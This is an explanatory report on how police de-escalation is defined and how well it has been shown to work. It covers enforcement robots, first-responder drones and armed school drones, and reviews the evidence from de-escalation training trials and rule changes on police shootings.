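# What the evidence on police de-escalation implies for autonomous enforcement and security systems

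## Police de-escalation and the machines now used in enforcement

Police de-escalation is the use of words and actions to lower the tension and immediacy of a confrontation, so that officers use less force or none. Officers usually do this by slowing the encounter down, keeping some distance, talking, and waiting for help. Calls for de-escalation training spread across the United States after a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014, and again after the murder of George Floyd in Minneapolis in 2020. By 2021, police in 77 of the 100 largest American cities had to de-escalate when possible, according to *Reassessing Police De-escalation Training* (Engel and Cherkauskas, 2026), a review for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank.

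The term "de-escalation" now appears in documents about machines. New York's police department, in *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), calls its ground robots tools that "support de-escalation efforts". A buyer or regulator has to decide what would make such a claim true. It could mean that the machine calms people, or only that it lets an officer stay behind a wall while someone else talks. Some official definitions count warnings as de-escalation and at least one counts force, so the claim could even cover a drone that orders a man to drop his gun and then sprays him with pepper gel.

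### An outcome or a set of techniques

De-escalation has a fairly settled meaning in nursing and psychiatry, but not in policing. Engel and Cherkauskas compared twelve definitions from legislation, police bodies and researchers, and found no clear consensus. Some describe an outcome, in which the encounter ends peacefully. Others describe techniques an officer uses to try to achieve that outcome, and these techniques can fail.

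The U.S. Congress defined de-escalation as a set of techniques in the *Law Enforcement De-Escalation Training Act of 2022*. The definition covers anything an officer does or communicates to stabilize a potentially violent encounter and make the threat less immediate, "so that more time, options, and resources can be called upon" to end it with less force or none. An attempt counts even if it fails, so under the statute an officer who tries to talk a man down and then shoots him has still de-escalated before using force.

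The *National Consensus Policy On Use Of Force* (2020), a model policy from the International Association of Chiefs of Police and other police organizations, contains the same sentence. It also gives examples, which Congress left out: command presence, advisements, warnings, verbal persuasion, and moving to a better position. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, in *Use of Force Terms Defined*, makes voluntary compliance the goal of de-escalation. The police in Tempe, Arizona, whose definition Engel and Cherkauskas reprint, list "the use of appropriate force" among the means of de-escalation.

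Unless a buyer first chooses a definition of de-escalation, a vendor could claim that almost any system "supports de-escalation." An order shouted from a drone is a warning, so it would count under the police chiefs' definition, and a burst of pepper spray might count in Tempe.

Police officers can use de-escalation techniques and still end up using force. Engel and Cherkauskas describe a study of more than 1,300 use-of-force reports from Oklahoma City, in which supervisors recorded some form of de-escalation in nearly 90 percent of the incidents. The reports exclude encounters that ended without force, and the supervisors were describing their own officers. Even so, the study shows that anyone writing a specification cannot treat a count of techniques as proof that a person came to less harm.

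Engel and Cherkauskas, following MacIsaac and colleagues, divide de-escalation techniques into relational and tactical ones. Relational techniques use listening, empathy and rapport to calm the person. Tactical techniques aim to resolve the situation with as little risk as possible. The Minneapolis Police Department's *De-Escalation* (2026) lists many techniques of both kinds. On the relational side, one officer should take the lead in talking, answer questions about why the police are there, and explain without threats how the person would benefit from cooperating. On the tactical side, officers can keep their distance, stay in cover, put a barrier between themselves and the person, call in negotiators or a behavioral crisis team, wait the person out, or leave and make the arrest another day.

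MacIsaac's group also count less-lethal weapons as a tactical technique. This is a second way that a definition of de-escalation can include force, and a specification ought to rule it out or at least mention it.

### Levels of force, and who may use them

Police trainers have long taught force as a series of rising levels. The National Institute of Justice's *Use-of-Force Continuum* gives a typical example. It starts with an officer's presence and then spoken commands, neither of which involves physical force, and rises through bare-handed control and less-lethal weapons to lethal force. The institute says an officer may move from one level to another in seconds.

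Minneapolis sets a lower threshold for force, which can include displaying a weapon, threatening someone with painful or restraining contact, or intentionally putting a person in fear of such contact. By that standard, a drone equipped with a pepper-gel nozzle may be using force when it hovers in front of someone, before it releases anything.

Less-lethal weapons, such as Tasers, pepper spray and batons, are meant to stop a person without killing, but they sometimes kill. *Lethal Restraint* (Alvarado Gamez, Bayly and colleagues, 2024), part of an investigation led by the Associated Press, documented 1,036 deaths between 2012 and 2021 that followed police force supposed to be less dangerous than a gun. The count includes deaths after holds and body blows as well as stun guns, and the force did not necessarily cause every death. Even so, a drone weapon advertised as "nonlethal" may still kill.

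The Constitution allows American police to use force that is objectively reasonable in the circumstances, a standard the Supreme Court set in *Graham v. Connor* (1989). The Department of Justice sets a stricter standard for its own officers, who may use force only when no reasonably effective, safe and feasible alternative appears to exist. The National Consensus Policy adds a duty to de-escalate before using force "whenever possible and appropriate". All of these rules are written for officers, so anyone buying a machine needs to know which officer is responsible for what it does.

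With a private guard there may be no such officer. In most American states a guard has roughly the powers of any other citizen, plus any the property owner can delegate. The guard can refuse entry, tell people to leave, briefly detain a suspected shoplifter, make a citizen's arrest where state law permits one, and use reasonable force in defense of self or others. Going further exposes the guard and the employer to ordinary criminal charges and lawsuits. *Graham v. Connor* usually does not apply, because the Fourth Amendment restrains the government and not private companies. South Carolina is one exception to these limited powers, since it gives licensed guards a sheriff's power of arrest on the property they protect. But a police department's duty to de-escalate generally does not apply to a robot in a shopping-center parking lot unless the contract or the state's licensing rules impose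 it.

### What each kind of machine decides

The legal survey *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) sorts police robots by their design, their function, and how much they can do without human intervention. Their autonomy matters most here, and a buyer has to ask about it for each action, since one system may choose only its own route while another may choose whom to approach.

Ground robots are among the least autonomous machines used in enforcement. Bomb squads and tactical teams send them into rooms where a person may be armed or barricaded. New York's models, including the four-legged "Digidog", carry cameras and two-way audio. An operator stays at the scene and controls all their movements remotely, and any words spoken through the robot come from a person.

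Drones used as first responders have gone further toward autonomy, though mostly in how they fly. Departments keep them in weatherproof boxes on rooftops and send one to an emergency call, often ahead of the patrol car. A retired California officer quoted in the FAA's *Drone Debrief* says the box opens and the drone takes off on a pre-programmed route to the call. A person normally still picks the call and runs the camera. In the Calgary Police Service's trial, that person is a sworn officer with pilot training. Dallas began its program on May 20, 2026 with eight remotely piloted aircraft made by Skydio, a large American supplier of police drones. Operators fly them from the department's real-time crime center, according to DroneXL (2026).

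Such programs are multiplying. By February 2026, more than 1,000 public safety agencies had received the federal waivers they need to automate drone flights, according to an article by Beryl Lipton on Techdirt. Regulators issued more of these waivers in the ten months after April 2025 than in the seven years before. The total overstates the number of police drones in the air, because a waiver only permits flights and some went to fire departments. Lawrence (2026) reports in *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* that Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, believes autonomous flight could let agencies expand without adding an operator for every drone. Once one person watches several aircraft, software will make some of the choices about where to hover and how close to come, even if nobody decides that it should.

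Patrol robots, which private security firms rent out and some police departments have tried, already choose their own movements. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, lists them among the machines police now deploy and says they carry high-definition live cameras and other surveillance equipment. They watch and record, and the common commercial models can relay the voice of a remote guard. They carry no weapons, and their autonomy is narrow, but a robot may roll toward a person without being told to, and a frightened or confused person may react to that.

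The last group is AI software that reads license plates or searches camera images for guns, then sends alerts for officers to act on. Police1, a trade publication for officers, describes a case in Palm Springs, California, in which a plate reader flagged a stolen car. Officers found the car, a police drone moved overhead, and the officers detained the driver without incident. This software cannot strike or spray anyone, but it can affect what armed officers believe before they arrive, so its mistakes can lead to the use of force, as a robot's can.

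### Armed machines at the end of 2026

No American police department is known to fly an armed drone on patrol or to emergency calls. In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation on November 30, Guariglia (2026) still treats armed drone enforcement as something for lawmakers to prevent, and says no laws protect residents from it. That claim is a little too broad, because North Dakota barred lethal weapons on police drones in 2015, although its statute did not bar Tasers and pepper spray.

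During a mass shooting in 2016, Dallas police fixed explosives to a wheeled bomb-disposal robot and used it to kill the gunman. People made the decision to kill him. After San Francisco's 2022 dispute over armed robots, the ACLU of Florida called the Dallas killing the first and only use of deadly force by robot in the country.

The nearest thing to an armed police drone today is a system installed in the corridors of Deltona High School in Florida. Its drones can flash strobes, sound sirens, release pepper gel and ram a person at about 60 miles an hour. They come from an Austin company that press reports call both Mithril Defense and Campus Guardian Angel. *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reported that at least nine schools in Florida, Georgia and Colorado were due to get them. As of July, no one had used them against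 a real attacker. In October, *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) described the Deltona system as one that remote pilots can deploy.

Several people share responsibility for force in this arrangement. A teacher presses a panic button, and company pilots in Austin fly the drone. According to The Washington Times (2025), only a sworn officer of the school district may authorize force. The Volusia County sheriff's office is a partner in the pilot program but does not fly the aircraft. So a private employee in another state uses the force, on the authority of an officer who may see the scene only through the drone's camera. A police policy that puts the duty to de-escalate on "sworn members", as Minneapolis's does, would bind the officer but not the pilot.

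Justin Marston, the company's chief executive, told Central Florida Public Media (2025) that the drones follow an escalation-of-force process, starting with a siren and an order to surrender and moving to pepper spray if the person does not obey. The order is a warning, so it would count as de-escalation under the police chiefs' examples. But the drones are designed to reach and disable an attacker within seconds, whereas the federal definition is based on gaining time. Speed is easy to justify when someone is shooting children, but harder to justify when a student pulls a knife in a fight, another case Marston has raised, because officers can often use distance and patience there instead. Florida plans to review violent incidents at the schools, measure response times and ask people whether they feel safer, but this would not show whether a drone's order ever persuaded anyone to surrender.

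Manufacturers' own rules do much to keep weapons off other police machines. Boston Dynamics, which makes Digidog, forbids customers to arm its robots. In 2022 Axon, the maker of the Taser, stopped developing a Taser drone for schools after most of its ethics board resigned. Such rules can change. In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation drew attention to a podcast interview in which Bry said that Skydio had been wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming its drones. Bry was answering a question about soldiers, and the foundation inferred that the same could apply to police. Its worry is still reasonable, given how many police departments fly Skydio drones.

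### Who does the de-escalating

No robot, drone or AI system has been shown to de-escalate a confrontation on its own. In the successes that police report, a machine supplies information or distance and people do the de-escalating. In Fairfax County, Virginia, a caller reported a man with a bow and arrow beside a road. A drone arrived first, and its video showed a man in a mental health crisis pointing a stick at passing cars. The police chief, Kevin Davis, said officers could then downgrade their response (WTOP, *'2026 difference maker'*, 2026). The drone corrected the mistake before armed officers acted on it, which may be the most useful thing a machine can do in such a call, but it did not communicate with the man or calm him.

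In Tulsa, Oklahoma, deputies used a drone's loudspeaker to talk to an armed, suicidal man from 200 yards away, and he eventually lay down and let them approach. DroneXL (2026) credits the technology with making a peaceful ending possible. That is plausible, though a single case cannot show what would have happened with a negotiator and a megaphone. The deputies themselves chose what to say. Their department also acknowledged that a voice from an aircraft overhead may affect a person in crisis differently from a voice on the ground.

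## Judging the trials of de-escalation training

Police training is hard to judge for the same reason as the drone in Tulsa. If a department teaches its officers to slow down and then records less force, the cause may be the course, a drop in arrests or a new chief. To find out, evaluators have to compare the trained officers with similar officers who have not taken the course.

In 2020 Robin Engel, a criminologist then at the University of Cincinnati, and two colleagues reviewed evaluations of de-escalation training in every profession. They found 64, mostly in nursing and psychiatry, and none in policing. According to Goh (2021), in *Did de-escalation successfully reduce serious use of force in Camden County*, almost all of them scored only 1 or 2 on a five-point scale of research quality, and many had no comparable untrained group. Trained staff generally reported better attitudes. The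 effect on violence was less clear, and in a few studies violence increased.

By March 2026, Engel and Cherkauskas had listed eight police studies that measured what officers did on the street and had a reasonable comparison group. An English trial missing from their review brings the total to nine. The results range from no effect to a 40 percent reduction in serious force, so a single figure doesn't show how much they vary.

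### How to grade an evaluation

How officers came to be trained matters most in judging a study, because volunteers may have been calmer than their colleagues before they took the course. Engel and Cherkauskas rank studies largely on this point. Descriptive studies, which measure force once, after the training, rank lowest. Studies that measure the same officers before and after training rank next, but they cannot separate the effect of the course from anything else that changed in the meantime. Quasi-experimental studies add an untrained comparison group or statistical controls. In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the training or who gets it first, so any differences between the groups before the training should be due to luck.

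A buyer should also check what the researchers measured. Many evaluations use only surveys, which are cheap to run. Engel and Cherkauskas list eight studies of officers' attitudes, none of which tested whether changes in attitude led to changes in behavior. The U.S. Justice Department paid for a course called Applied De-escalation Tactics, meant to prepare police trainers to teach their own departments. The trainers' attitudes mostly improved, but none of the first group went on to deliver the full course in their departments.

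In a trial in Fayetteville, North Carolina, and Tucson, Arizona, Kyle McLean and colleagues tested a course called Tact, Tactics and Trust on 451 officers, who received between 13 and 27 hours of instruction. Afterwards the officers gave more weight to treating people fairly, which would have made the course look successful if the trial had only surveyed them, but their use of force did not change significantly.

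Even a randomized trial of behavior in the field can mislead. Officers usually write the force reports themselves, and training may change what they write. Trained officers may influence untrained colleagues, which makes the two groups look more alike and hides a real effect. The effect of a course may also last six months and then wear off, after the researchers have stopped collecting data.

### Staggered training as an experiment

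The best-known trial, in Louisville, Kentucky, tested ICAT (Integrating Communications, Assessment and Tactics), a course from the Police Executive Research Forum, a membership organization of police leaders. ICAT teaches officers to assess a situation step by step, recognize and talk to a person in crisis, and use distance and cover to gain time. It is meant for encounters with people who are unarmed or have a weapon other than a gun. *Examining the Impact of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics* (Engel, Corsaro and colleagues, 2020) reported the first results.

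Louisville planned to train everyone, so the researchers could not keep a permanently untrained group. They instead used a stepped-wedge design, in which every group eventually takes the course, in random order. They sorted the city's nine patrol divisions into three groups with similar numbers of officers, crime rates and arrest rates. Divisions 1, 6 and 8 took the 16-hour course between February and May 2019, Divisions 4, 5 and 7 between May and August, and Divisions 2, 3 and 9 between September and November. By the end, 1,049 officers had taken it.

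The training was staggered. In early September 2019, Division 1 had finished the course and Division 2 had not started, so the researchers could compare Division 1 with its own past and with Division 2 in the same weeks. A citywide drop in force caused by the weather or a new policy should have appeared in both divisions.

The researchers combined these comparisons in a regression on monthly counts from January 2018 to April 2020. In simplified form, the model is:

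log(expected count) = constant + β × trained + division effect + time effect

"Trained" is 0 before a division's turn for training and 1 afterwards. The division effect allows for some divisions always seeing more force than others, and the time effect allows for changes by month and year. The coefficient β measures the difference associated with training after these adjustments. For the number of people subjected to force, β was −0.329. Because the model uses logarithms, this is converted by taking the exponential, which gives 0.72, or 28 percent fewer people. The same calculation gives 26 percent fewer injured members of the public and 36 percent fewer injured officers.

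These estimates have wide margins of error. The published standard errors imply 95 percent intervals of about 8 to 44 percent for the reduction in force and about 3 to 44 percent for the reduction in injuries to the public. For officer injuries, the interval runs from a 60 percent reduction to a 1 percent increase. The officer-injury result is statistically significant at the usual level only if one assumes beforehand that the training could not have increased those injuries.

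Injuries to the public fell by almost the same proportion as the use of force. People were therefore about as likely as before to be hurt when officers used force, and fewer were hurt because officers used it less often. About half of these injuries were minor enough to need no medical attention.

Louisville's random draw also provides weaker evidence than readers might expect from a randomized trial, because three groups can be put in only six orders. Even if the course did nothing, there was a one-in-six chance of drawing the order that made it look best. The case for a real effect therefore depends heavily on the regression's assumptions about how much force varies from month to month.

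Arrests also fell by 11.5 percent as the training rolled out, which complicates the result because officers who make fewer arrests have fewer occasions to use force. Force fell by 28 percent, so force per arrest fell by about 19 percent. Engel, Corsaro and colleagues tested whether force had fallen by more than arrests. The evidence that it had was weak when they counted all arrests and somewhat stronger when they counted only arrests without a warrant, where officers have more choice. If the course taught officers to avoid needless arrests, the part of the reduction that came from fewer arrests is a benefit of the training. If arrests fell for some other reason, the 28 percent figure overstates the training's effect.

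During the trial, Louisville also restricted traffic stops in August 2019 and rewrote its force policy in October. Comparing divisions in the same month controls for such changes if they affect every division equally, but the limit on traffic stops might have affected some more than others.

The Justice Department's program-rating service, CrimeSolutions, rates ICAT "Effective" based on this one study. Its summary gives a baseline of 124 injured citizens for 2018, but the Louisville report gives that number for January to April alone and 355 for the full year.

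### The repeat in Indianapolis and the English trial

A trial in one city needs repeating, and Engel and Corsaro ran another in Indianapolis with Ryan Motz and Cherkauskas. *Evaluation of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) Training* (2025) describes this trial, which also used a stepped-wedge design and included 1,563 officers in six patrol districts. The number of people subjected to force fell by 19.6 percent and the number injured by 25.2 percent, and both fell by more than arrests did. The number of injured officers did not change significantly.

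Indianapolis had cut the course to eight hours and dropped the practice scenarios, which trainers often regard as the most valuable part. But the shorter course was associated with a substantial reduction. The full study was still under peer review in March 2026.

The English trial tested a different course on more officers. *The Impact of Training on Use of Force by Police* (Sanders, Bancroft and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,843 officers in Avon and Somerset, a force in southwest England that covers Bristol and Bath. The old refresher course drilled physical techniques until officers could do them automatically. The new one took 12 hours over two days. Apart from a little time on a fitness test and first aid, officers spent it acting out five common situations, including a street fight, a domestic incident and a stop and search. They could pause or rewind a scene to try it differently.

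About 35 officers took the course each week for a year. In any given week of the trial, 11.2 percent of the officers still waiting for the course used force at least once. Training lowered that likelihood by 8.0 to 10.9 percent, depending on how the researchers adjusted for time. This amounts to about 0.7 fewer uses of force per officer per year. The College of Policing's *New public and personal safety training introduced* puts the reduction at around 1,200 incidents a year for the whole force. The likelihood that an officer's use of force injured a member of the public fell by about a third.

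The title of the English paper calls it a randomized trial, but officers took the course when their annual refresher fell due, not in a random order. The researchers argue that this date is unrelated to how often an officer uses force. Records from before the trial mostly support them, since officers trained early and late in the year differed only trivially. A harder problem is that officers who had taken the new course had also been trained more recently than those still waiting, so some of the effect could come from having had any refresher lately.

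Fewer uses of force could also mean that officers were doing less police work. Sanders and colleagues found little sign of this. Arrests rose by 4.4 percent in the year of the trial. Searches fell by 20 percent, less than the 26 percent fall across England and Wales.

### Courses that made no measurable difference

Cincinnati's results are the hardest to reconcile with the view that ICAT's content is enough. The city's police wrote their own course based on ICAT and taught it to 893 officers in three four-hour blocks. A quasi-experimental study by Engel's team found no effect on force or on injuries to the public or officers. Engel and Cherkauskas suggest that spreading the blocks over a long period may have diluted the training. That is possible, but they proposed this after seeing the result, and nobody has tested it.

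Course length did not predict which courses worked. Eight hours of training was associated with a 20 percent reduction in Indianapolis, 12 hours with no reduction in Cincinnati, and up to 27 hours with no clear reduction in Fayetteville and Tucson. A contract that specifies only the length of de-escalation training would therefore do little to ensure that the training works.

A result of "no effect" usually means that the researchers could not distinguish the change from zero, and a small trial may miss a real benefit. This is a constant problem because police use force so rarely. In Camden, New Jersey, the average officer was involved in one serious use of force about every two years.

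### When untrained officers change too

The influence of trained officers on untrained ones matters most in Camden, where Goh studied the police in two ways and got different results.

Goh first followed 432 officers month by month and compared each officer's use of serious force before and after training. "Serious" meant anything beyond a takedown, such as punches, pepper spray, batons, Tasers or guns. Serious force rose by an estimated 29 percent after ICAT, but the change was not statistically significant. The interval ran from a 17 percent reduction to a doubling, so this part of the study rules out very little.

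Goh then looked at the whole department. No other New Jersey city closely resembles Camden, so Goh used a method called synthetic control, which compares the department with a weighted mix of other police departments. Goh chose the weights so that the mix closely followed Camden's record before the training. The gap that opened afterwards is the estimated effect. Serious force in Camden fell to about 40 percent below the level in the mix.

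Goh attributes the two different results to spillover. Camden chose well-respected officers to teach the course, and colleagues who had not yet taken it may have copied them. If so, comparing trained with untrained officers in Camden would show little difference because both groups had changed, while comparing Camden with other cities would show the whole improvement.

The dates make it hard to believe that this explains the full 40 percent. Goh's comparison with other cities ends in December 2016 and counts the training as starting in May 2015. Until September 2016, only 71 officers had taken any de-escalation course, and that course came from a different vendor, which then closed. ICAT began in the last months of the comparison. So for most of the period in which serious force fell, at most about one officer in six had been trained, and none in ICAT. Engel and Cherkauskas still list Camden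 as an evaluation of ICAT.

A simpler explanation is that Camden had dissolved its police department in 2013 and started again under the county, with new rules, more foot patrols and better use-of-force records. Goh says this reorganization may have mattered more than the training. Goh ran the same analysis on cities that had not trained their officers, to see how often a large gap appears by chance. Among the 30 cities where the method worked acceptably, Camden's gap was unusually large, but it ranked third, behind two cities without the training.

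Researchers can limit spillover by training whole districts together, as in Louisville, so that officers mostly work alongside others at the same stage. Engel, Corsaro and colleagues found that 38 of 40 randomly sampled Louisville officers were still working in the division where they had trained. In Avon and Somerset, trained and untrained officers could work side by side. Sanders and colleagues found no clear sign that officers still waiting for the course used less force as more of their colleagues completed it. If there was some spillover, the course's true effect would be larger than the published estimate.

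### Who writes down the force

Each of these results depends on forms that police filled in. In Louisville, a commanding officer writes the report after the officers involved report using force. In Avon and Somerset, the officer who used force completes it. A course that makes officers more self-conscious about force might lead them to leave out a borderline shove, which would exaggerate the benefit of training, or to record it more carefully, which would hide that benefit.

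Injury counts help somewhat in checking for underreporting, because an injury is harder to leave out of a report than a shove. In Avon and Somerset, injuries to the public fell proportionally more than use of force, which would be surprising if officers had merely stopped reporting minor incidents. But officers also record the injuries, so this check is only partly independent. In Tempe, Arizona, and Virginia Beach, Virginia, researchers avoided much of the underreporting problem by watching body-camera footage.

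The departments also count different things. Louisville counts people subjected to force, and leaves out simple control holds unless someone is hurt or complains of injury. Avon and Somerset counts any force by each officer, including handcuffing people who cooperate, which made up 27 percent of its reports. Goh's main figure for Camden leaves out holds and takedowns. The smaller reduction in England, 11 percent compared with 28 percent in Louisville, therefore does not prove that the English course was worse. When Sanders and colleagues looked only at physical force, such as restraints and handcuffing people who resisted, the reduction was 14 percent.

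The table sets out all nine studies. The results for Chicago, Tempe, Virginia Beach, Cincinnati, and Fayetteville and Tucson come from the review by Engel and Cherkauskas.

| Place | How officers were assigned | Officers | Hours | Use of force | Public injured | Officers injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisville | Random order, by division | 1,049 | 16 | 28% fewer people | 26% fewer | 36% fewer, borderline |
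| Indianapolis | Random order, stepped-wedge | 1,563 | 8 | 20% fewer people | 25% fewer | No significant change |
| Avon and Somerset | By date refresher fell due | 1,843 | 12 | 8–11% lower weekly likelihood | About a third lower likelihood | No significant change |
| Chicago | Random | 2,070 | 16 | 23% lower | Not measured | 48% lower, all on-duty injuries |
| Tempe | Random | 216 | 10 | No overall change | 58% lower | No significant change |
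| Virginia Beach | Random | 294 | 11 | No significant change | Not measured | Not measured |
| Fayetteville and Tucson | Random | 451 | 13–27 | No significant change | Not measured | Not measured |
| Cincinnati | Not random | 893 | 12 | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| Camden | Not random | 432 | Not given | Serious force 40% lower for department, no change by officer | Not measured | Not measured |

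None of these studies is large enough to say whether training prevents deaths, which are far rarer than injuries.

### Who ran the studies

Engel and Cherkauskas co-wrote the 2026 review, and three of the eight studies it assesses are partly their own work. Engel co-wrote the Louisville, Indianapolis and Cincinnati studies, and Cherkauskas worked on the last two. Engel also co-wrote the 2020 review and advises 21CP Solutions, a policing consultancy where Cherkauskas used to work. The Police Executive Research Forum, which created ICAT, helped the research team in Louisville, though a private foundation paid for the research.

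There is no sign that this distorted the results. The same team reported the failure in Cincinnati, and the 2026 review acknowledges that the evidence is thin and that most courses have never been seriously tested. But it does affect how much confidence to place in the evidence for ICAT. Engel and Cherkauskas count three evaluations of the course. Camden's result mostly predates ICAT, which leaves two trials by one group of researchers. A third trial by independent researchers would add more than another review.

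The English trial has similar ties. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, designed the course, and two of its staff co-wrote the paper. The College also paid for the study, according to King's College London's *Police use of force study finds significant reductions through new training*.

### What police reforms usually achieve

One way to judge a claimed 28 percent reduction is to compare it with the results of other attempts to reduce force. In *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025) combined 18 American studies, half of them randomized trials, for the American Institutes for Research, a nonprofit research organization. Ten of the studies tested body cameras and only five tested training of any kind, so the result applies to police reform in general and is only limited evidence about de-escalation.

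On average, force was 11 percent lower with a reform than without one. The 95 percent interval ran from a 25 percent reduction to a 5 percent increase, so the average effect could be zero. Complaints against officers were 18 percent lower, and that result was uncertain too.

Jefferys and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, which describes what might happen in the next department to try something similar. That is more useful to a police chief or a buyer than a confidence interval, which describes the uncertainty about the average. For force, the prediction interval ran from a 35 percent reduction to a 22 percent increase, so a reform that helps on average could still leave a particular city worse off.

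Louisville's 28 percent is toward the favorable end of that range. First trials often show larger effects than later ones, and the reduction in Indianapolis was smaller. For a new department, a reduction of 10 or 20 percent is a better estimate than 28, and there may be no reduction at all.

The meta-analysis also suggests that training works better when participation is voluntary. In the two studies where officers or departments had volunteered, force and complaints fell by 31 percent on average. Where participation was compulsory, there was no significant change. Two studies are too few to be sure that volunteering matters, and the difference could be due to chance. Still, a trial with volunteers may show a larger effect than a department will get when it orders everyone to attend.

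Few of the 18 studies checked whether officers carried out the reform as intended, so when a course fails, it is often impossible to tell whether the ideas were wrong or nobody used them.

### How long the effects last

Nobody knows how long a reduction in force lasts, partly because a stepped-wedge trial has no untrained group left for comparison once the last group has taken the course. The Louisville study had at most about a year of records after each division's training. In the first four months of 2020, Louisville officers used force against 30 percent fewer people than in the same months of the two previous years. But every division had taken the course by then, and the pandemic had begun before the period ended, so the drop is weak evidence about whether the training was still working.

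The surveys give some reason to worry that the training's effects fade. More than three-quarters of Louisville officers reacted well to ICAT immediately after the course. Four to six months later, 63 percent called its strategies useful and 57 percent would recommend it. Officers' views of people in crisis improved and then slipped back, although their greater reluctance to use force seemed to last. Many of the gains in attitude also faded in Indianapolis. It would be unwise to assume that the effects of one course last an officer's whole career, but this does not prove that use of force rose again, since attitudes are a poor guide to behavior.

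Supervisors may influence how often officers use de-escalation training. Indianapolis officers whose supervisors reinforced the training were 1.7 times as likely to say they often used its skills. Fewer than a quarter of supervisors there reported reinforcing it frequently. These figures are self-reported, and officers who like the course may simply notice encouragement more.

Better evidence will take time. The College of Policing's *Public and personal safety training (PPST)* describes a study of English and Welsh forces that will link training records to force reports and examine how results change with time since training. The study began in April 2026 and should finish in April 2029. Because it is observational, it will have to account for any other differences between officers trained long ago and those trained recently.

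### Does slowing down endanger officers?

Many officers distrust de-escalation because they think it will get them hurt. Critics argue that it encourages slow responses to situations that can suddenly turn violent. Waiting helps only if the other person stays put, and someone with a knife can use a pause to come closer. Fear of being hurt is widespread. In Louisville, 85 percent of officers agreed that there was a good chance they would be assaulted on the job.

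Supporters reply that ICAT teaches officers to slow things down while keeping a safe distance and using cover, rather than to stand in the open and wait. Distance and cover also protect officers, who give up that protection if they rush in to grab someone.

The injury figures support the case for de-escalation training, but they are less decisive than some summaries suggest. Six of the nine studies measured injuries to officers, and none found a significant increase. Louisville reported a 36 percent reduction. Chicago's 48 percent reduction is based on days off work after any on-duty injury, which can include injuries unrelated to force.

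The studies in Louisville and in Avon and Somerset found similar changes in officer injuries but described them differently. Engel, Corsaro and colleagues called their 36 percent reduction significant. Sanders and colleagues reported no significant effect, but their best estimate was also a reduction, of about 28 percent. The interval around each estimate runs from roughly 60 percent fewer injuries to slightly more. Together, the studies make a large increase in injuries unlikely, and they suggest a reduction but don't prove one.

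Louisville's count of injured officers includes only encounters where police used force, so it would miss an officer who was hurt while talking to someone if police then used no force. Serious injuries and deaths of officers are too rare for any of these trials to detect a change. ICAT is designed for encounters with people who don't have guns, so its results cannot show that slowing down is safe when the person is holding one.

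## Estimating what reduces deaths

The training trials provide almost no evidence about police killings because killings, though common across the United States, are rare in any one department. Mapping Police Violence's *U.S. Police Violence in 2025* (2026), which the campaign group Campaign Zero compiles from news reports and official records, counted at least 1,314 people killed by police that year. The country had about 770,000 sworn officers in 2024, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Policing* (2021), a set of charts updated in May 2026. That is about one death a year for every 586 officers.

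The eight American training studies covered about 7,000 officers in total. At the national rate, those officers would kill about 12 people a year, and Louisville's 1,049 officers would kill about two. If Louisville's total fell from two to one, nobody could tell whether the training or chance caused the drop.

### How many deaths a trial would need

To test whether a course cuts deaths by 25 percent, researchers could randomly split officers into two equal groups, train one, and count the people each group kills. By convention, they would want an 80 percent chance of detecting the reduction if it is real (the trial's "power") and at most a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when there is none.

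Call the expected number of deaths in the untrained group D. The trained group should then have 0.75D, a gap of 0.25D. For rare, independent events, the variance of a count is about equal to its expected value, so the standard error of the gap is the square root of D + 0.75D, or 1.75D. To meet both conventions, the gap has to be 2.8 standard errors wide: 1.96 for the 5 percent limit and 0.84 for the power. Solving for D gives:

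D = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.75 / 0.25² ≈ 220 deaths

At one death per 586 officers a year, 220 deaths correspond to about 129,000 officer-years in each group. A trial that enrolled a third of all the officers in the country could finish in a year. If Louisville split its own officers into two groups, its trial would take about 250 years.

The inputs are uncertain, but not enough to change the conclusion. Davis Vanguard's *Mapping Police Violence* (2026) reported a lower count of 1,201 deaths for 2025, and Drug Policy Facts' *Local Police Departments in the US* gives 708,000 officers for 2020. Substituting either figure puts the requirement between about 120,000 and 140,000 officer-years. The formula also treats deaths as independent, but some departments kill far more people than others, so a trial that assigned whole departments would need more officer-years.

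The actual reduction may also be smaller than 25 percent. ICAT is meant for encounters with people who don't have guns, and Mapping Police Violence estimates that 52 percent of the people police killed in 2025 had one. Suppose training cut the other deaths by 28 percent, the same as Louisville's reduction in use of force, and had no effect when the person had a gun. Total deaths would then fall by about 13 percent, and a trial would need roughly four times as many officers to detect that as to detect a 25 percent reduction.

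| Reduction in deaths | Deaths needed in the untrained group | Officer-years in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47 | 28,000 |
| 25% | 220 | 129,000 |
| 13% | 870 | 510,000 |
| 10% | 1,490 | 870,000 |

No training trial will come close to these numbers. Most of the evidence on deaths comes from studies of rule changes, because a new rule can cover every officer in a large city, or in the whole country, for years. Some of these studies count everyone the police shoot, including people who survive, which gives researchers more cases.

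### New York's 1972 shooting rules

Before August 1972, New York police could shoot to defend life or to arrest people for certain violent felonies, as state law allowed. That month, the department issued a much stricter directive. Officers had to try every other reasonable means before firing. They could not fire warning shots, endanger bystanders, or shoot at or from a moving vehicle unless its occupants were using deadly force other than the vehicle itself. A board chaired by the department's highest-ranking officer would review every shot.

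James Fyfe, who worked at the city's police academy, compared the 85 weeks before the directive with the 176 weeks after it in *Administrative Interventions Upon Police Shooting Discretion* (1978). He used reports covering 3,827 instances of officers firing their guns between 1971 and 1975. The number of officers firing fell 30 percent, from 18.4 a week to 12.9. The number firing to stop a crime or an escape fell from 3.9 a week to 0.6.

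Some of that drop was in warning shots, which were not aimed at anyone. Without these, the number of officers firing to defend life or stop a crime fell about 27 percent, from 12.6 a week to 9.3. The number of people killed fell from 1.6 a week to 1.0. In both periods, about 9 percent of the people involved in these shooting incidents died, so deaths fell because there were fewer incidents, not because the shootings became less lethal.

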